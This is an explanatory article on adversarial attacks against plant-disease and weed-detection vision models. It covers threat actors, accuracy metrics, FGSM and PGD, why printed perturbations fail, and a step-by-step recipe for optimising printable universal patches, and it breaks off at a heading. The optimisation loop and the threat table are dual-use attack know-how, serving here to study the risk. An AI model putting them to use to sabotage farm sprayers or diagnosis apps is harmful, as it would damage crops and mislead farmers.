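# Physical adversarial patches against plant disease and weed detection models

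## How plant disease and weed vision works, and who might attack it

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, often small enough to fit on a sticker, computed to make an image-recognition model give a wrong output. Researchers have studied such patches since 2017, mostly against models that detect road signs, vehicles and people. Farms now use the same kind of model. Phone apps identify leaf diseases from photographs, drones scout crops from the air, and spot sprayers open their nozzles only where a neural network detects a weed in the camera image.

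The closest anyone has come to a patch attack on a farm is an August 2026 study, *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed patches against models that recognise diseases of cassava, a tropical root crop, and pasted them into image files. Four small patches brought several of the models close to zero accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a test with a printed patch, a real plant and a disease or weed model, so we can only infer what a sticker would do in a field, partly from this digital work and partly from printed patches in other industries.

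### Three kinds of model

A classifier takes in an image and gives the whole image one label, such as "mosaic disease" or "weed". The usual design is the convolutional neural network. Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe its main parts in *Applications of deep learning in precision weed management*. Convolutional layers run small filters over the image to pick out features such as edges and corners, pooling layers shrink the resulting maps to save computation, and a final fully connected layer turns the result into a score for each label. A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into small squares and uses self-attention to calculate how much each square should count in interpreting every other one. The literature also calls these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.

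Developers of farm models usually take a network already trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs and retrain it on plants, which greatly reduces the amount of labelling needed. Rai and colleagues found this method in most of the 60 weed papers they reviewed. The method may also help an attacker, since the starting network is often public and the finished model may keep some of its weaknesses.

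An object detector also locates things in the image. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software discards the boxes that score too low. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Deep learning–based approaches for weed detection in crops*, write that the lighter detectors run in real time on the small computers that drones and field robots carry, but often miss small weeds and weeds partly covered by the crop. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so it can trace the outline of a weed growing right against a crop stem. It needs more computation, and training images with the plants marked pixel by pixel.

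The attacker's task depends on the type of model. To fool a classifier, a patch only has to change one answer. To fool a detector, it has to suppress a correct bounding box or produce a false one, and to fool a segmentation model, it has to change the labels of pixels it doesn't cover. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, a 2025 paper on printed patches, rates detectors as harder to attack than classifiers. Most of the plant evidence comes from classifiers, so it may overstate how easily detectors can be fooled.

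### One leaf and one weed

A farmer in Uganda might photograph a sick cassava leaf and use an app built on one of the models that Wu and colleagues tested to identify the problem. Their image collection holds 21,397 photographs from field surveys in Uganda. Farmers took most of the pictures in real gardens, and experts sorted them into bacterial blight, brown streak disease, mosaic disease, green mite damage and healthy leaves.

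The photograph measures 800 by 600 pixels. The software crops out a 224 by 224 piece, rescales its pixel values to between 0 and 1, and divides it into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The transformer processes these squares in twelve layers and outputs five scores. The highest score is the diagnosis, which the app would presumably show with some advice on treatment. The crop covers only about a tenth of the photograph, so an attacker's sticker that falls outside it never reaches the model. An app that shrank the whole photograph instead would include the sticker, but with fewer pixels to show its pattern.

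*Precision robotic spot-spraying* (Rahimi Azghadi, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoWeed, a weed sprayer the team built for sugarcane and tested on farms in Queensland. A camera points straight down from at least a metre above the ground and captures a strip at least 1.6 metres wide, roughly the distance between cane rows. A small onboard computer crops the centre of each frame into two equal tiles and runs a classifier on each. If the output for a tile is "weed", a valve opens and that tile's nozzle sprays without anyone checking the image.

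This sprayer uses a classifier, even though its job is to locate weeds. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues chose one because deciding whether a tile contains a weed is easier than tracing the weed's outline. The task is still not very easy, because nutgrass, one of their main targets, resembles young sugarcane in colour and shape. The team collected about 1.4 million images and annotated some 236,000 of them to train models for particular sites. Across 25 hectares of trials, the machine was 97% as effective as spraying the whole field and used 35% less herbicide.

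*Field Test and Evaluation of A Smart Sprayer for Precision Weeding* describes another design, a sprayer that pairs a detector with nozzles one centimetre apart. Some farms gather images first and spray later from a map, which gives a person time to notice something odd. Older spot sprayers such as WeedSeeker react to near-infrared light from any living plant. They can't tell crop from weed, so they suit only bare ground and give an attacker no crop-or-weed decision to corrupt.

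### Words for attacks, and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The attacker can change every pixel slightly, usually too faintly to see (a whole-image perturbation), or change only a small area by as much as they like (an adversarial patch). *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that researchers study patches with physical use in mind. A universal patch is one pattern meant to work on many images. An attacker would want to print this kind because they can't make a new sticker for each frame of a moving camera.

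In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients. Gradients show how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, so the attacker can use them to work out which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and may see only the model's answers. One workaround is to compute the patch on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. A patch that does is said to transfer.

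Whether an attack uses a patch and whether it is white-box are separate questions, which the plant literature sometimes confuses. Wu and colleagues contrast patch attacks with white-box attacks and call patches more practical because white-box methods need full access to the model. Yet their own method is a white-box patch attack, since it uses the model's gradients and attention maps to decide where the patch goes. They describe their set-up as a test "under strong attack access", which is much more access than a vandal with a printer would have.

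Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. The best model in the cassava study reached a respectable 85.1%, but 61% of the photographs show mosaic disease, so a program that always answered "mosaic" would score 61%.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, and the attack success rate is the share on which the attacker achieves their goal. In an untargeted attack, that goal is any wrong label. If an attacker puts patches on 100 leaves that a model classifies correctly and 32 change label, robust accuracy is 68% and the success rate is 32%. The two add up to 100% only because the model classified every leaf correctly before the attack and any wrong label counts as a success. If all the leaves were diseased and the attacker needed the model to label them "healthy", but only 10 of the 32 got that label,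 the targeted success rate would be 10%.

Which images are counted matters just as much. Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 leaves correctly, and only 68 after an attack. Robust accuracy over all images is again 68%, but the attack has flipped only 17 of the 85 correct answers, or 20%. Wu and colleagues define robust accuracy over correctly classified images and report 68% for their best model with a single patch, which would mean the patch flipped about a third of the correct answers. In one passage, however, they describe a fall "from 85% to 68%", which compares that figure with a clean accuracy that counts all images. If the 68% also counts all images, the patch flipped about a fifth of the correct answers.

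Counting successful attacks is even more arbitrary for detectors, because someone has to decide when a box counts. *PAD* (2024), a paper on defences, tests against printed patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there. It sets a minimum confidence of 0.30 and a minimum overlap of 0.10 (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover). Different thresholds would give a different success rate on the same photographs. For a sprayer, the natural count would be weeds missed and nozzles wrongly opened, which none of these measures gives directly.

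### Four levels of test

In a digital test, the researcher pastes the pattern into the image file, so its pixels reach the model exactly as computed, unaltered by printing, sunlight or a lens. The cassava study used only digital tests. It is therefore weak evidence about stickers, but it is realistic for an attacker who can edit a photograph before uploading it.

A simulated physical test adds computed changes in light, blur, angle or scale. One elaborate example is AttackScenes, a three-dimensional simulation of real surroundings described in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems. Researchers can use it to try a pattern before printing it. Simulated tests are limited because they include only the disturbances their programmers thought of.

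In a printed test, somebody prints the pattern, places it in a scene and photographs it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) credits early printed tests with showing that adversarial examples could survive being printed and photographed again, so an attacker no longer needed access to the data going into the model. The photographs in *PAD* also show printed patches, which vary in size, shape, angle and lighting.

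A field test is a printed test under the working conditions of the system under attack. For a spot sprayer, that means using its own boom-mounted camera at working speed over a real crop, in wind and dust. The AutoWeed trials met these conditions but included no attacker. Testing a printed patch beside a potted plant in an office would be a printed test but not a field test.

### Who might do it, and what they can reach

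Wu and colleagues suggest that attackers could put camouflaged stickers on plants or camera lenses, and that a sticker resembling a leaf could mislead a drone or a farm robot. They tested neither, so this is conjecture, though it is reasonable about access because fields are open and hard to watch. The table lists the places where an attacker could interfere and what the same person could do there without machine learning, which papers on adversarial attacks tend to leave out.

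| Point of access | What the attacker would do | Who could get there | The cruder alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Stick a printed pattern on it | Vandal, fraudulent claimant | Damage the plant |
| Field | Lay printed patterns between the rows | Vandal, competitor | Scatter weed seed, or spray the crop by hand |
| Lens | Fix a small sticker to the camera | Anyone who can get into the machine shed | Smear it with mud |
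| Uploaded image | Edit the file before sending it | Fraudulent claimant | Send a photograph of a different plant |
| Model file | Copy it to compute a white-box attack, or alter it | Competitor who owns the product, hostile state | Disable the software |

A vandal can reach leaves and soil but probably knows nothing about the model, so they would have to rely on a universal patch that transfers from other models. The motive could be a grudge or a protest. A patch that triggers false alarms would defeat the purpose of someone protesting pesticides, because it makes the machine spray more.

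A rival manufacturer who wants a sprayer to fail at a demonstration is better placed to attack it, because they can buy one, feed it images for months and perhaps copy the model out of it. Copying the model would turn a black-box problem into a white-box one. Phone apps that run their model on the phone have the same weakness, since any user with the skill can extract the model file.

A fraudulent claimant wants a specific wrong answer, such as a disease diagnosis on a healthy crop to support an insurance claim. This only makes sense if an insurer or compensation scheme accepts an app's output as evidence. In that case, the claimant controls the leaf, the light and the camera, and can try as many times as the app allows. The claimant could also photograph a neighbour's diseased plant instead of using a patch.

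A hostile state has the skill and money to use adversarial patches, but it seems unlikely to place them in fields, because a patch works only within a camera's view. A state that wanted to harm a harvest would do much more damage by tampering with a software update sent to thousands of machines, which wouldn't require a patch.

In nearly every row of the table, the crude method is cheaper and more reliable than the patch. The patch's advantage is deniability. A scrap of printed plastic in a field looks like litter, the machine shows no damage, and the failure looks like one of the mistakes these models make anyway.

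### What a wrong answer costs

There is a rough limit to the harm a sprayer's false alarms can cause if the crop tolerates the herbicide, as sugarcane tolerates the selective product used on nutgrass. An attack that opened every nozzle on AutoWeed would turn it back into an ordinary broadcast sprayer, which most farms already use. The grower would lose the 35% saving and some of the benefit to local water. In the trials, the average herbicide concentration in irrigation runoff was 39% lower than after broadcast spraying, and the total load was 54% lower. With a herbicide that kills any plant it touches, a false alarm on a crop plant destroys the plant.

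A missed weed costs the farmer less at first but can cost more later. It takes light, water and nutrients from the crop, and because weeds multiply fast, the larger loss may come the following season. But one sticker can hide at most the weeds in the same tile during a single pass, and it isn't obvious that an attacker could place enough stickers to matter across a field.

In disease detection, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. A farmer who is told that a plant is healthy leaves it standing, and if it has mosaic or brown streak, which are both viral, it can infect the plants around it. After a false alarm, the farmer wastes a treatment or pulls up a healthy plant. A third error is mistaking one disease for another, which an untargeted success rate does not distinguish from the other errors. Someone who treats for mites when the plant has a virus wastes the treatment and leaves the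 infection in place. Unlike the sprayer, the farmer can look at the leaf and take another photograph if the answer seems odd.

### What the record holds

Many attacks on food and farming have been documented, but they are very different from adversarial patches. Ransomware locks a company's files until it pays, and using it requires no knowledge of plants. AgFunderNews' *Ransomware attacks on food and ag expected to rise* (2025) reports that the Food and Ag-ISAC, the American industry's centre for sharing information on cyber threats, counted 212 ransomware attacks on the sector in 2024, up from 167 the year before. Johnson's *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* reports a further rise of nearly 23% in 2025. Ribeiro's *Food and Ag-ISAC finds 72 active threat actors* reports that the same centre identified 72 active adversaries, a mix of state groups and criminals after money.

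Official assessments of precision agriculture are also mostly about data. The FBI's *Smart Farming May Increase Cyber Targeting Against US Food and Agriculture Sector* (2016), a joint notice with the US Department of Agriculture, warns of bulk theft of farm data, ransomware, and activists who might destroy data in protest at pesticides or genetically modified crops. It mentions drone photography only as data that farmers collect and combine, and does not discuss fooling an image model. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, assessed precision agriculture in 2024 and listed three obstacles to adoption: high purchase costs, disputes over who owns and shares farm data, and a lack of common standards. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the department's own inspectors, did examine the security of AI systems and found that the required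 controls were not fully in place, but it covered the department's systems rather than farm machines.

Warnings about attacks on the machines themselves are all conditional. According to a text on the USDA website, AI-driven farm tools "may be targeted by hackers". The Conversation's *Rise of precision agriculture exposes food system to new threats* argues that the technology creates opportunities for extremists, terrorists and hostile governments to attack farm machinery. Carson and Logan (2025) examine domestic extremists in the United States, including environmentally motivated ones, as a threat to food and agriculture, and consider the role of precision-agriculture technology. These sources discuss motive and opportunity, but none describes an actual case of someone deceiving a crop camera.

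No real-world attack on these models has been publicly reported, whether with a patch or any other adversarial example. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack could easily be mistaken for normal error. Zhao and Wang cite a simulation in which a sprayer with a modern detector covers 93% of the weeds by treating 30% of the field. The sprayer misses the other 7% without any attack, and a farmer would be unlikely to suspect a patch if it missed a few more. Still, the most likely explanation is that nobody has tried, since people who attack farms for money already have a profitable method.

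## Whole-image perturbations and why they are hard to print

Most published attacks on plant disease models perturb the whole image instead of adding a patch. These attacks work very well on image files but much less well when printed, because printers and cameras alter the exact pixel values that the attacks depend on.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced. According to *Evasion Attacks* (2026), it remains an important baseline because it is easy to interpret and needs little computation. The formula is:

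x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas the attacker adjusts x to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel value, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε.

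A hypothetical model takes three pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, computes the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.5, and classifies the leaf as diseased if the score is positive. A diseased leaf with pixels 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 scores 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it is classified correctly. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−1.90, +2.85, −0.95). Shifting each pixel by ε = 0.01 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives 0.49, 0.31 and 0.19. The score is now 1.96 − 1.86 + 0.38 − 0.5 = −0.02, and the model classifies the leaf as healthy.

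The score fell by 0.12, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the three weights. A real network often takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, so changes far too small to see can add up to a large shift in the score. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score much less because most of its positive and negative effects cancel out. In a linear model with equally large weights, the coordinated changes would move the score nearly 400 times as far as random ones typically do.

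Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so many papers give ε as a fraction of 255. An ε of 1/255 allows a change of one brightness step. The 0.01 in the example is about two and a half steps.

### Many small steps

A deep network isn't linear, so the gradient is only a reliable guide close to the original image. Once the pixels have moved, some of its signs may flip. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

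xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and keeps it within the valid brightness range. If α were 0.004 in the three-pixel example, the first pixel would go from 0.500 to 0.496 and then 0.492. A third step would take it to 0.488, and the projection would return it to 0.490. FGSM gives the same value because the gradient of this toy model never changes sign. In a deep network, the gradient can change sign between steps, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

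PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed range. The basic iterative method, which many plant papers also use, is nearly the same but starts from the original image. *Evasion Attacks* credits Madry and colleagues with popularizing PGD and notes that researchers often treat it as the stronger white-box test.

### Apple leaves

Luo, Li and Zheng (2021) report in *A Study of Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification* that they were the first to study such attacks on plant disease models. They used 3,171 photographs from PlantVillage, a public image collection, showing apple leaves that were healthy or had scab, black rot or cedar apple rust. They retrained four well-known networks on 80% of the photographs and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was between 99.67% and 100%, whether the networks had to name the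 disease or only tell diseased leaves from healthy ones.

They then ran FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a wrong label. They varied ε from 0.2/255 to 4/255. Accuracy fell sharply as ε grew, and the three iterative attacks lowered it more than FGSM did. The VGG-16 network held up best but still lost a lot of accuracy.

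Luo and colleagues show accuracy under attack only as curves, so the damage is hard to quantify. Their tables cover the unattacked models and some detectors for altered images, which they tested as a defence. The curves are also easy to misread because the team attacked only a random half of the test images. An attack that succeeded every time would therefore leave accuracy near 50%, and a point at 60% means an accuracy of only about 20% on the attacked images.

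The smallest perturbations in the study are also of little use to a real attacker. An ordinary photograph stores pixel values as whole numbers, so saving the altered file rounds away a change of a fifth of a step. Perturbations of 1/255 or more avoid this problem, and the study's examples at 1/255 are still hard to tell from the originals by eye.

### Two attempts at a stronger attack

Two papers from Guilin University of Technology in China try to improve on FGSM. Both start from a version with momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients so that a single unusual gradient has less effect on the attack's direction. In *Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack Using SimAM-EfficientNet and GP-MI-FGSM*, You, Lu and Tang (2023) compute each gradient on a resized, contrast-adjusted copy of the image. They reason that the resulting perturbation depends less on the particular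 model used to compute it and should transfer better to others. However, they report results for white-box attacks, which don't show whether the perturbation transfers better.

Their abstract gives an error rate of 87.6% under attack for their own network, which classifies 99.31% of PlantVillage images correctly without an attack. Other papers have repeated the 87.6%, but it doesn't match the results section, where the attack succeeds on 92.1% of images with a standard EfficientNet. They report that this is 1.5 points more than with their own network, which implies 90.6% for theirs, and they also write that their model's accuracy fell by "about 91%". The conclusion is much the same either way, but the higher figure has better support in the paper.

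Li and Lu (2023), in *Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack based CL-CondenseNetV2 and WT-MI-FGSM*, replace the resizing step with a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse shapes from its fine detail. They also use PlantVillage, with the same ε and ten steps. Their success rate is the share of all attacked images that the model misclassifies, including the 1–2% it would misclassify without the attack.

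| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Their own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 92.1% | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 93.2% | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| With wavelets and contrast adjustment | 99.4% | 96.9% | 89.8% |

The second row is odd because going from one step to ten adds only about half a point on the paper's own network, whereas the iterative attacks on apple leaves were clearly stronger than FGSM. Ten steps against an undefended network would normally come close to 100%, so the iterative attacks in this row may not have been working properly.

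The size of these perturbations is also unclear, because both papers set ε to 0.3 without stating the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is over 76 brightness steps, which anyone would notice, yet both papers describe the changes as too small for the eye to detect. If pixels run from 0 to 255, it is less than a third of a step and would disappear when the image was saved. Li and Lu mention standardising their images by mean and standard deviation. With the values most developers use, 0.3 would then be about 17 steps, still more than four times the largest perturbation in the apple study.

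Comparing the three papers is not a reliable way to rank the attacks or the networks. VGG-16 was the most robust network on apple leaves and the weakest in both Guilin papers. The reversal could be due to the size of the perturbation or the number of classes, which was at most four in the apple-leaf paper and 38 in the Guilin papers.

### Newer models

More recent studies disagree even about whether the damage is large. In *Multi-Scale Convolutional Reconstruction Defense Against Adversarial and Real-World Corruptions in Plant Disease Recognition*, Bappi, Shakhakarmi and colleagues tested ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, on pepper, potato and tomato leaves. They used FGSM and PGD, both with ε at 8/255, and a bundle of attacks called AutoAttack. Accuracy fell from 98.98% to 65.22%. But the 65.22% figure pools the attacks with 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as fog, blur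 and JPEG artefacts. The paper breaks results down by attack only for the defended model, so the undefended model's accuracy under the attacks alone could have been much lower.

*LeafyVGG-16*, a May 2026 preprint, reports the opposite result for a tomato model with 93% accuracy. FGSM with ε between 0.01 and 0.05 lowered its accuracy by between 1% and 7.5%, and ten steps of PGD had about the same effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 is nearly 13 brightness steps, over three times the maximum in the apple study, so such a small loss would be surprising in a model without any special defence. One possible explanation is again the pixel scale. Some standard software for VGG-16 uses values up to 255, and on that scale 0.05 is negligible, so it would be premature to conclude that tomato models are safer.

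Developers have also begun to build vision-language models for plants, which answer questions about a photograph in ordinary sentences. *BananaVLM* (2026), a model for banana diseases, passes the image through a vision encoder called CLIP and feeds the result into Vicuna, a language model. Nobody seems to have published an attack on a plant model of this kind. The nearest evidence is about LLaVA, a general-purpose model that also uses a CLIP encoder. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), perturbations of 4/255 made the standard LLaVA output text of the attacker's choice, such as "Vaccines are dangerous", in 100% of attempts. If BananaVLM has the same weakness, an attacker could make it recommend a particular treatment as well as name the wrong disease.

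### What a printer and a camera destroy

All of these attacks were digital. In the classic printed test, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered photographs of everyday subjects next to the originals, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photos through a classifier. They also measured a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after this treatment. Some perturbations survived, but the conditions favored the attack. The pages were photographed in normal indoor light with the camera pointed roughly straight at them, and printed codes let software crop each picture automatically.

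Later work was less encouraging for attackers. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) reports that viewpoint changes and camera noise make such attacks hard to carry out physically, and that strong physical attacks need large perturbations. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that an invisible perturbation is trivial to compute digitally but loses effect when printed or filmed. The perturbation may be only four brightness steps out of 255, and a printer that makes a green slightly too dark can easily introduce a larger error.

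Misalignment probably weakens the attack more than random noise does. In the linear approximation, noise partly averages out, for the same reason that random changes barely move the score. But the attacker's pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values depends on each change landing on the right pixel. If the image shifts by one pixel, many of the changes move the score the wrong way. If the camera is further away, each pixel it captures covers several neighbouring changes, which cancel out.

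*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) gives an example of how delicate the pattern can be. A classifier labelled an altered photograph of a dog "tennis ball" with 76% confidence. Cropping a single line of pixels lowered the confidence to 50%, and a little more cropping returned the label to a breed of retriever. This is only one image, so we can't infer from it how often cropping defeats an attack.

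Compression can also remove a perturbation, even if the image is never printed. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and much of a faint perturbation is fine detail. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found that JPEG compression often reversed small FGSM changes but failed against larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats restored some accuracy against FGSM and its iterative form, with JPEG2000 being more effective.

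On a farm, a whole-image perturbation would have to cover the soil, the sky and the neighbouring leaves as well as the diseased one, and nobody can print on all of those. It is also usually computed for one particular photograph, so an attacker can't prepare it before the camera takes that photograph. Kurakin and colleagues avoided both problems by printing the entire picture. A fraudulent claimant could photograph such a print to get past an app that only accepts live camera shots.

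### Intercepting a photograph

An attacker who can change the image file doesn't need to print anything. Luo and colleagues describe such an attack on disease-detection services that take smartphone uploads, in which the attacker intercepts the farmer's photograph, adds a perturbation and sends it on. They didn't try it on a working service.

The attacker would first have to get access to the image file. Apps normally encrypt their uploads, so the attacker would probably need malware on the phone, access to the server or a badly configured connection. A sprayer like AutoWeed classifies its images on board and has no upload to intercept, but a drone service that processes its pictures remotely might.

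Access to the model is the next obstacle. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) points out that FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks and that operators often keep the details of their models private. Luo and colleagues answer that an attack computed with the help of the public network a plant model was built from can transfer to that model. This is plausible, but their experiments used the finished models directly, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain without that access.

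The altered image must still fool the model after the service processes it. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) notes that social platforms change uploaded images in other ways besides compression, and that the same compression format can give very different results at different settings. A disease service that shrinks a large phone photograph to 224 by 224 pixels would blur a perturbation computed at full size. A skilled attacker can allow for this by including an approximation of the resizing or compression when computing the perturbation, as several methods cited in that paper do for JPEG.

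Someone with this much access could simply change the diagnosis on its way back to the farmer, but a perturbation is harder to trace because the stored photograph still looks like the farmer's leaf. This invisibility is a drawback for insurance fraud, because if a claimant uses a perturbation to get a healthy crop diagnosed as diseased, any assessor who opens the file will see a healthy leaf.

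## How a printable patch is computed

Unlike a whole-image perturbation, a patch can be bold enough to still work after being printed and photographed, and the attacker can finish it before anyone takes the photograph.

### Pasting a pattern into a picture

A patch replaces part of the picture outright:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For example, a patch with values 0.9 and 0.1 might cover the middle two pixels of a row with brightness 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The first term keeps the outer pixels and sets the middle ones to zero, and the second term adds the patch, giving 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The patch completely replaces the pixels under it, as a sticker hides the leaf beneath it.

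A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so the attacker controls 3,072 colour values instead of all 150,528. The patch can be any shape. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed their patterns on eyeglass frames, which took up about 6.5% of a face photograph.

### One round of the loop

The attacker starts with random colours, or one flat colour, and improves the pattern over hundreds of rounds. The model's parameters stay fixed and only the pattern changes. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, describe the procedure clearly for a patch that hides people from a detector. Against a leaf classifier, one round would go like this:

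1. Take a batch of photographs of diseased leaves, and pick a random position, angle, size and brightness for the patch in each.
2. Transform the pattern to match and paste it in with the equation above.
3. Run the model on the altered photographs.
4. Compute the loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. If the goal is the label "healthy", the loss can be −log P(healthy), averaged over the batch. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.1.
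5. Work backwards through the model, the pasting and the transformation to find how the loss depends on each colour value in the pattern, and shift each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and start again with a new batch.

In symbols, steps 5 and 6 are p ← clip(p − η · ∇ₚL, 0, 1), where L is the loss and η is the step size. This resembles PGD, except that the only limit on each value is the valid colour range.

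According to Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, an early attack on detectors called DPatch did not clip its pixel values. Its patterns contained values outside the range an image can hold, so they could not be printed.

Step 5 works only if the gradient can pass through every operation between the pattern and the loss. Rotation, scaling and brightness changes allow this because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted sum of pixels in the original pattern. The attacker can also paste the patch first and then transform the whole photograph, which makes more sense for camera blur because blur affects both leaf and patch.

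An attacker without access to the gradients has to estimate them. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, describes methods that send many slightly different images to the model and track how the output changes. One of them, HardBeat, needs only the predicted label. An attacker could use it against a phone app that accepts unlimited photographs, but not against a sprayer they can't query.

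Any test of such an attack needs a control, since a patch can cause errors just by covering something important. Thys and colleagues pasted squares of random noise over people in the same way as their computed patches. The detector still found 87% of the people behind noise, but only 26% of those behind the best computed patch. This control matters even more on a leaf, where a blank sticker over the lesions could change the model's output from "diseased" to "healthy".

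### Averaging over many views

Suppose an attacker wants a disease model to label a sick leaf "healthy" and has two candidate patterns. The table gives made-up values for the probability the model assigns to "healthy" with each pattern in four views.

| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, good light | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Turned by 20 degrees | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| In shade | 0.10 | 0.55 |
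| From further away | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.575 |

An attacker who optimises only for the straight view might get pattern A, which outperforms pattern B in that view but fails in every other. If the model has only two labels, A fools it in one view and B fools it in three.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method that finds patterns like B and named it expectation over transformation. Its objective is:

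maximise E[log P(y | t(x'))] − λ · E[d(t(x'), t(x))]

E is the average over random transformations t, such as rotations or changes of light, and y is the label the attacker wants. The second term, with the distance d and the weight λ, keeps the altered object looking like the original. A patch attacker who doesn't need this resemblance can drop the term. Averaging over every possible transformation is infeasible, so each round of the loop samples a few new ones.

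The logarithm affects which pattern scores highest. In the example, the average of the log probabilities is −1.74 for A and −0.57 for B, so B again scores higher. A third pattern that scores 0.90 in three views and 0.01 in the last has an average probability of 0.68, which is higher than B's, and it also succeeds in three views. But its log average is only −1.23, below B's, because the near-zero probability in one view lowers the average so much. An attacker who needs the model to be wrong in only most of the frames might do better by leaving out the views where the patch has almost no chance of working.

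Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled everyday images, with a random target label for each. Over 1,000 random views per photograph, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. The views were simulated and came from the same distribution the method had optimised for, so the test shows that the optimisation works, but not that the distribution resembles the real world.

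Choosing that distribution is the attacker's main guess. Adding more viewing conditions generally requires a larger change to the image. A patch lying flat under AutoWeed's downward-facing camera would vary little in size, but it could land at any angle, so the attacker would have to cover every rotation. Phone photos are harder to cover because the user can stand at any distance and tilt the camera.

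### The toaster sticker

The printed universal patch goes back to Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. Earlier printed attacks altered a particular object, such as a stop sign, or a particular person's glasses. This group wanted a sticker that would work in any scene, so they averaged over photographs and positions as well as transformations:

p̂ = arg max E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

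The operation A transforms the pattern p by t and pastes it into the photograph x at position l, and ŷ is the target label. The average is taken over all the training photographs, so the pattern can't depend on any particular background.

"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) used "toaster" as its target label. In its best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The paper also tested each patch digitally by pasting it into 400 random photographs at each of several sizes. A picture of a real toaster, used as the control, was much less effective than the computed patches.

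Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, and so learns to pick the most salient one. On this account, the patch is more salient than any real object. Sharma and colleagues reject this explanation, pointing to LaVAN, a later patch that was smaller and similarly effective. However, LaVAN could lose much of its effect when moved slightly.

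The group also averaged over models, training one patch against five ImageNet networks at once and another against four before testing it on the fifth. An attacker on a farm would have to do something similar, but would probably need to train stand-in models on leaf or weed photographs first, because a cassava model doesn't have the labels of a public ImageNet network, such as "toaster".

The paper's only physical evidence is photographs and a video, with no success rate, and the sticker comes with instructions to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. The group also tried the patch on a phone app it wasn't designed to fool. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suspect this was partly because they hadn't optimised the colours for printing.

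### Which label, and for how many photographs

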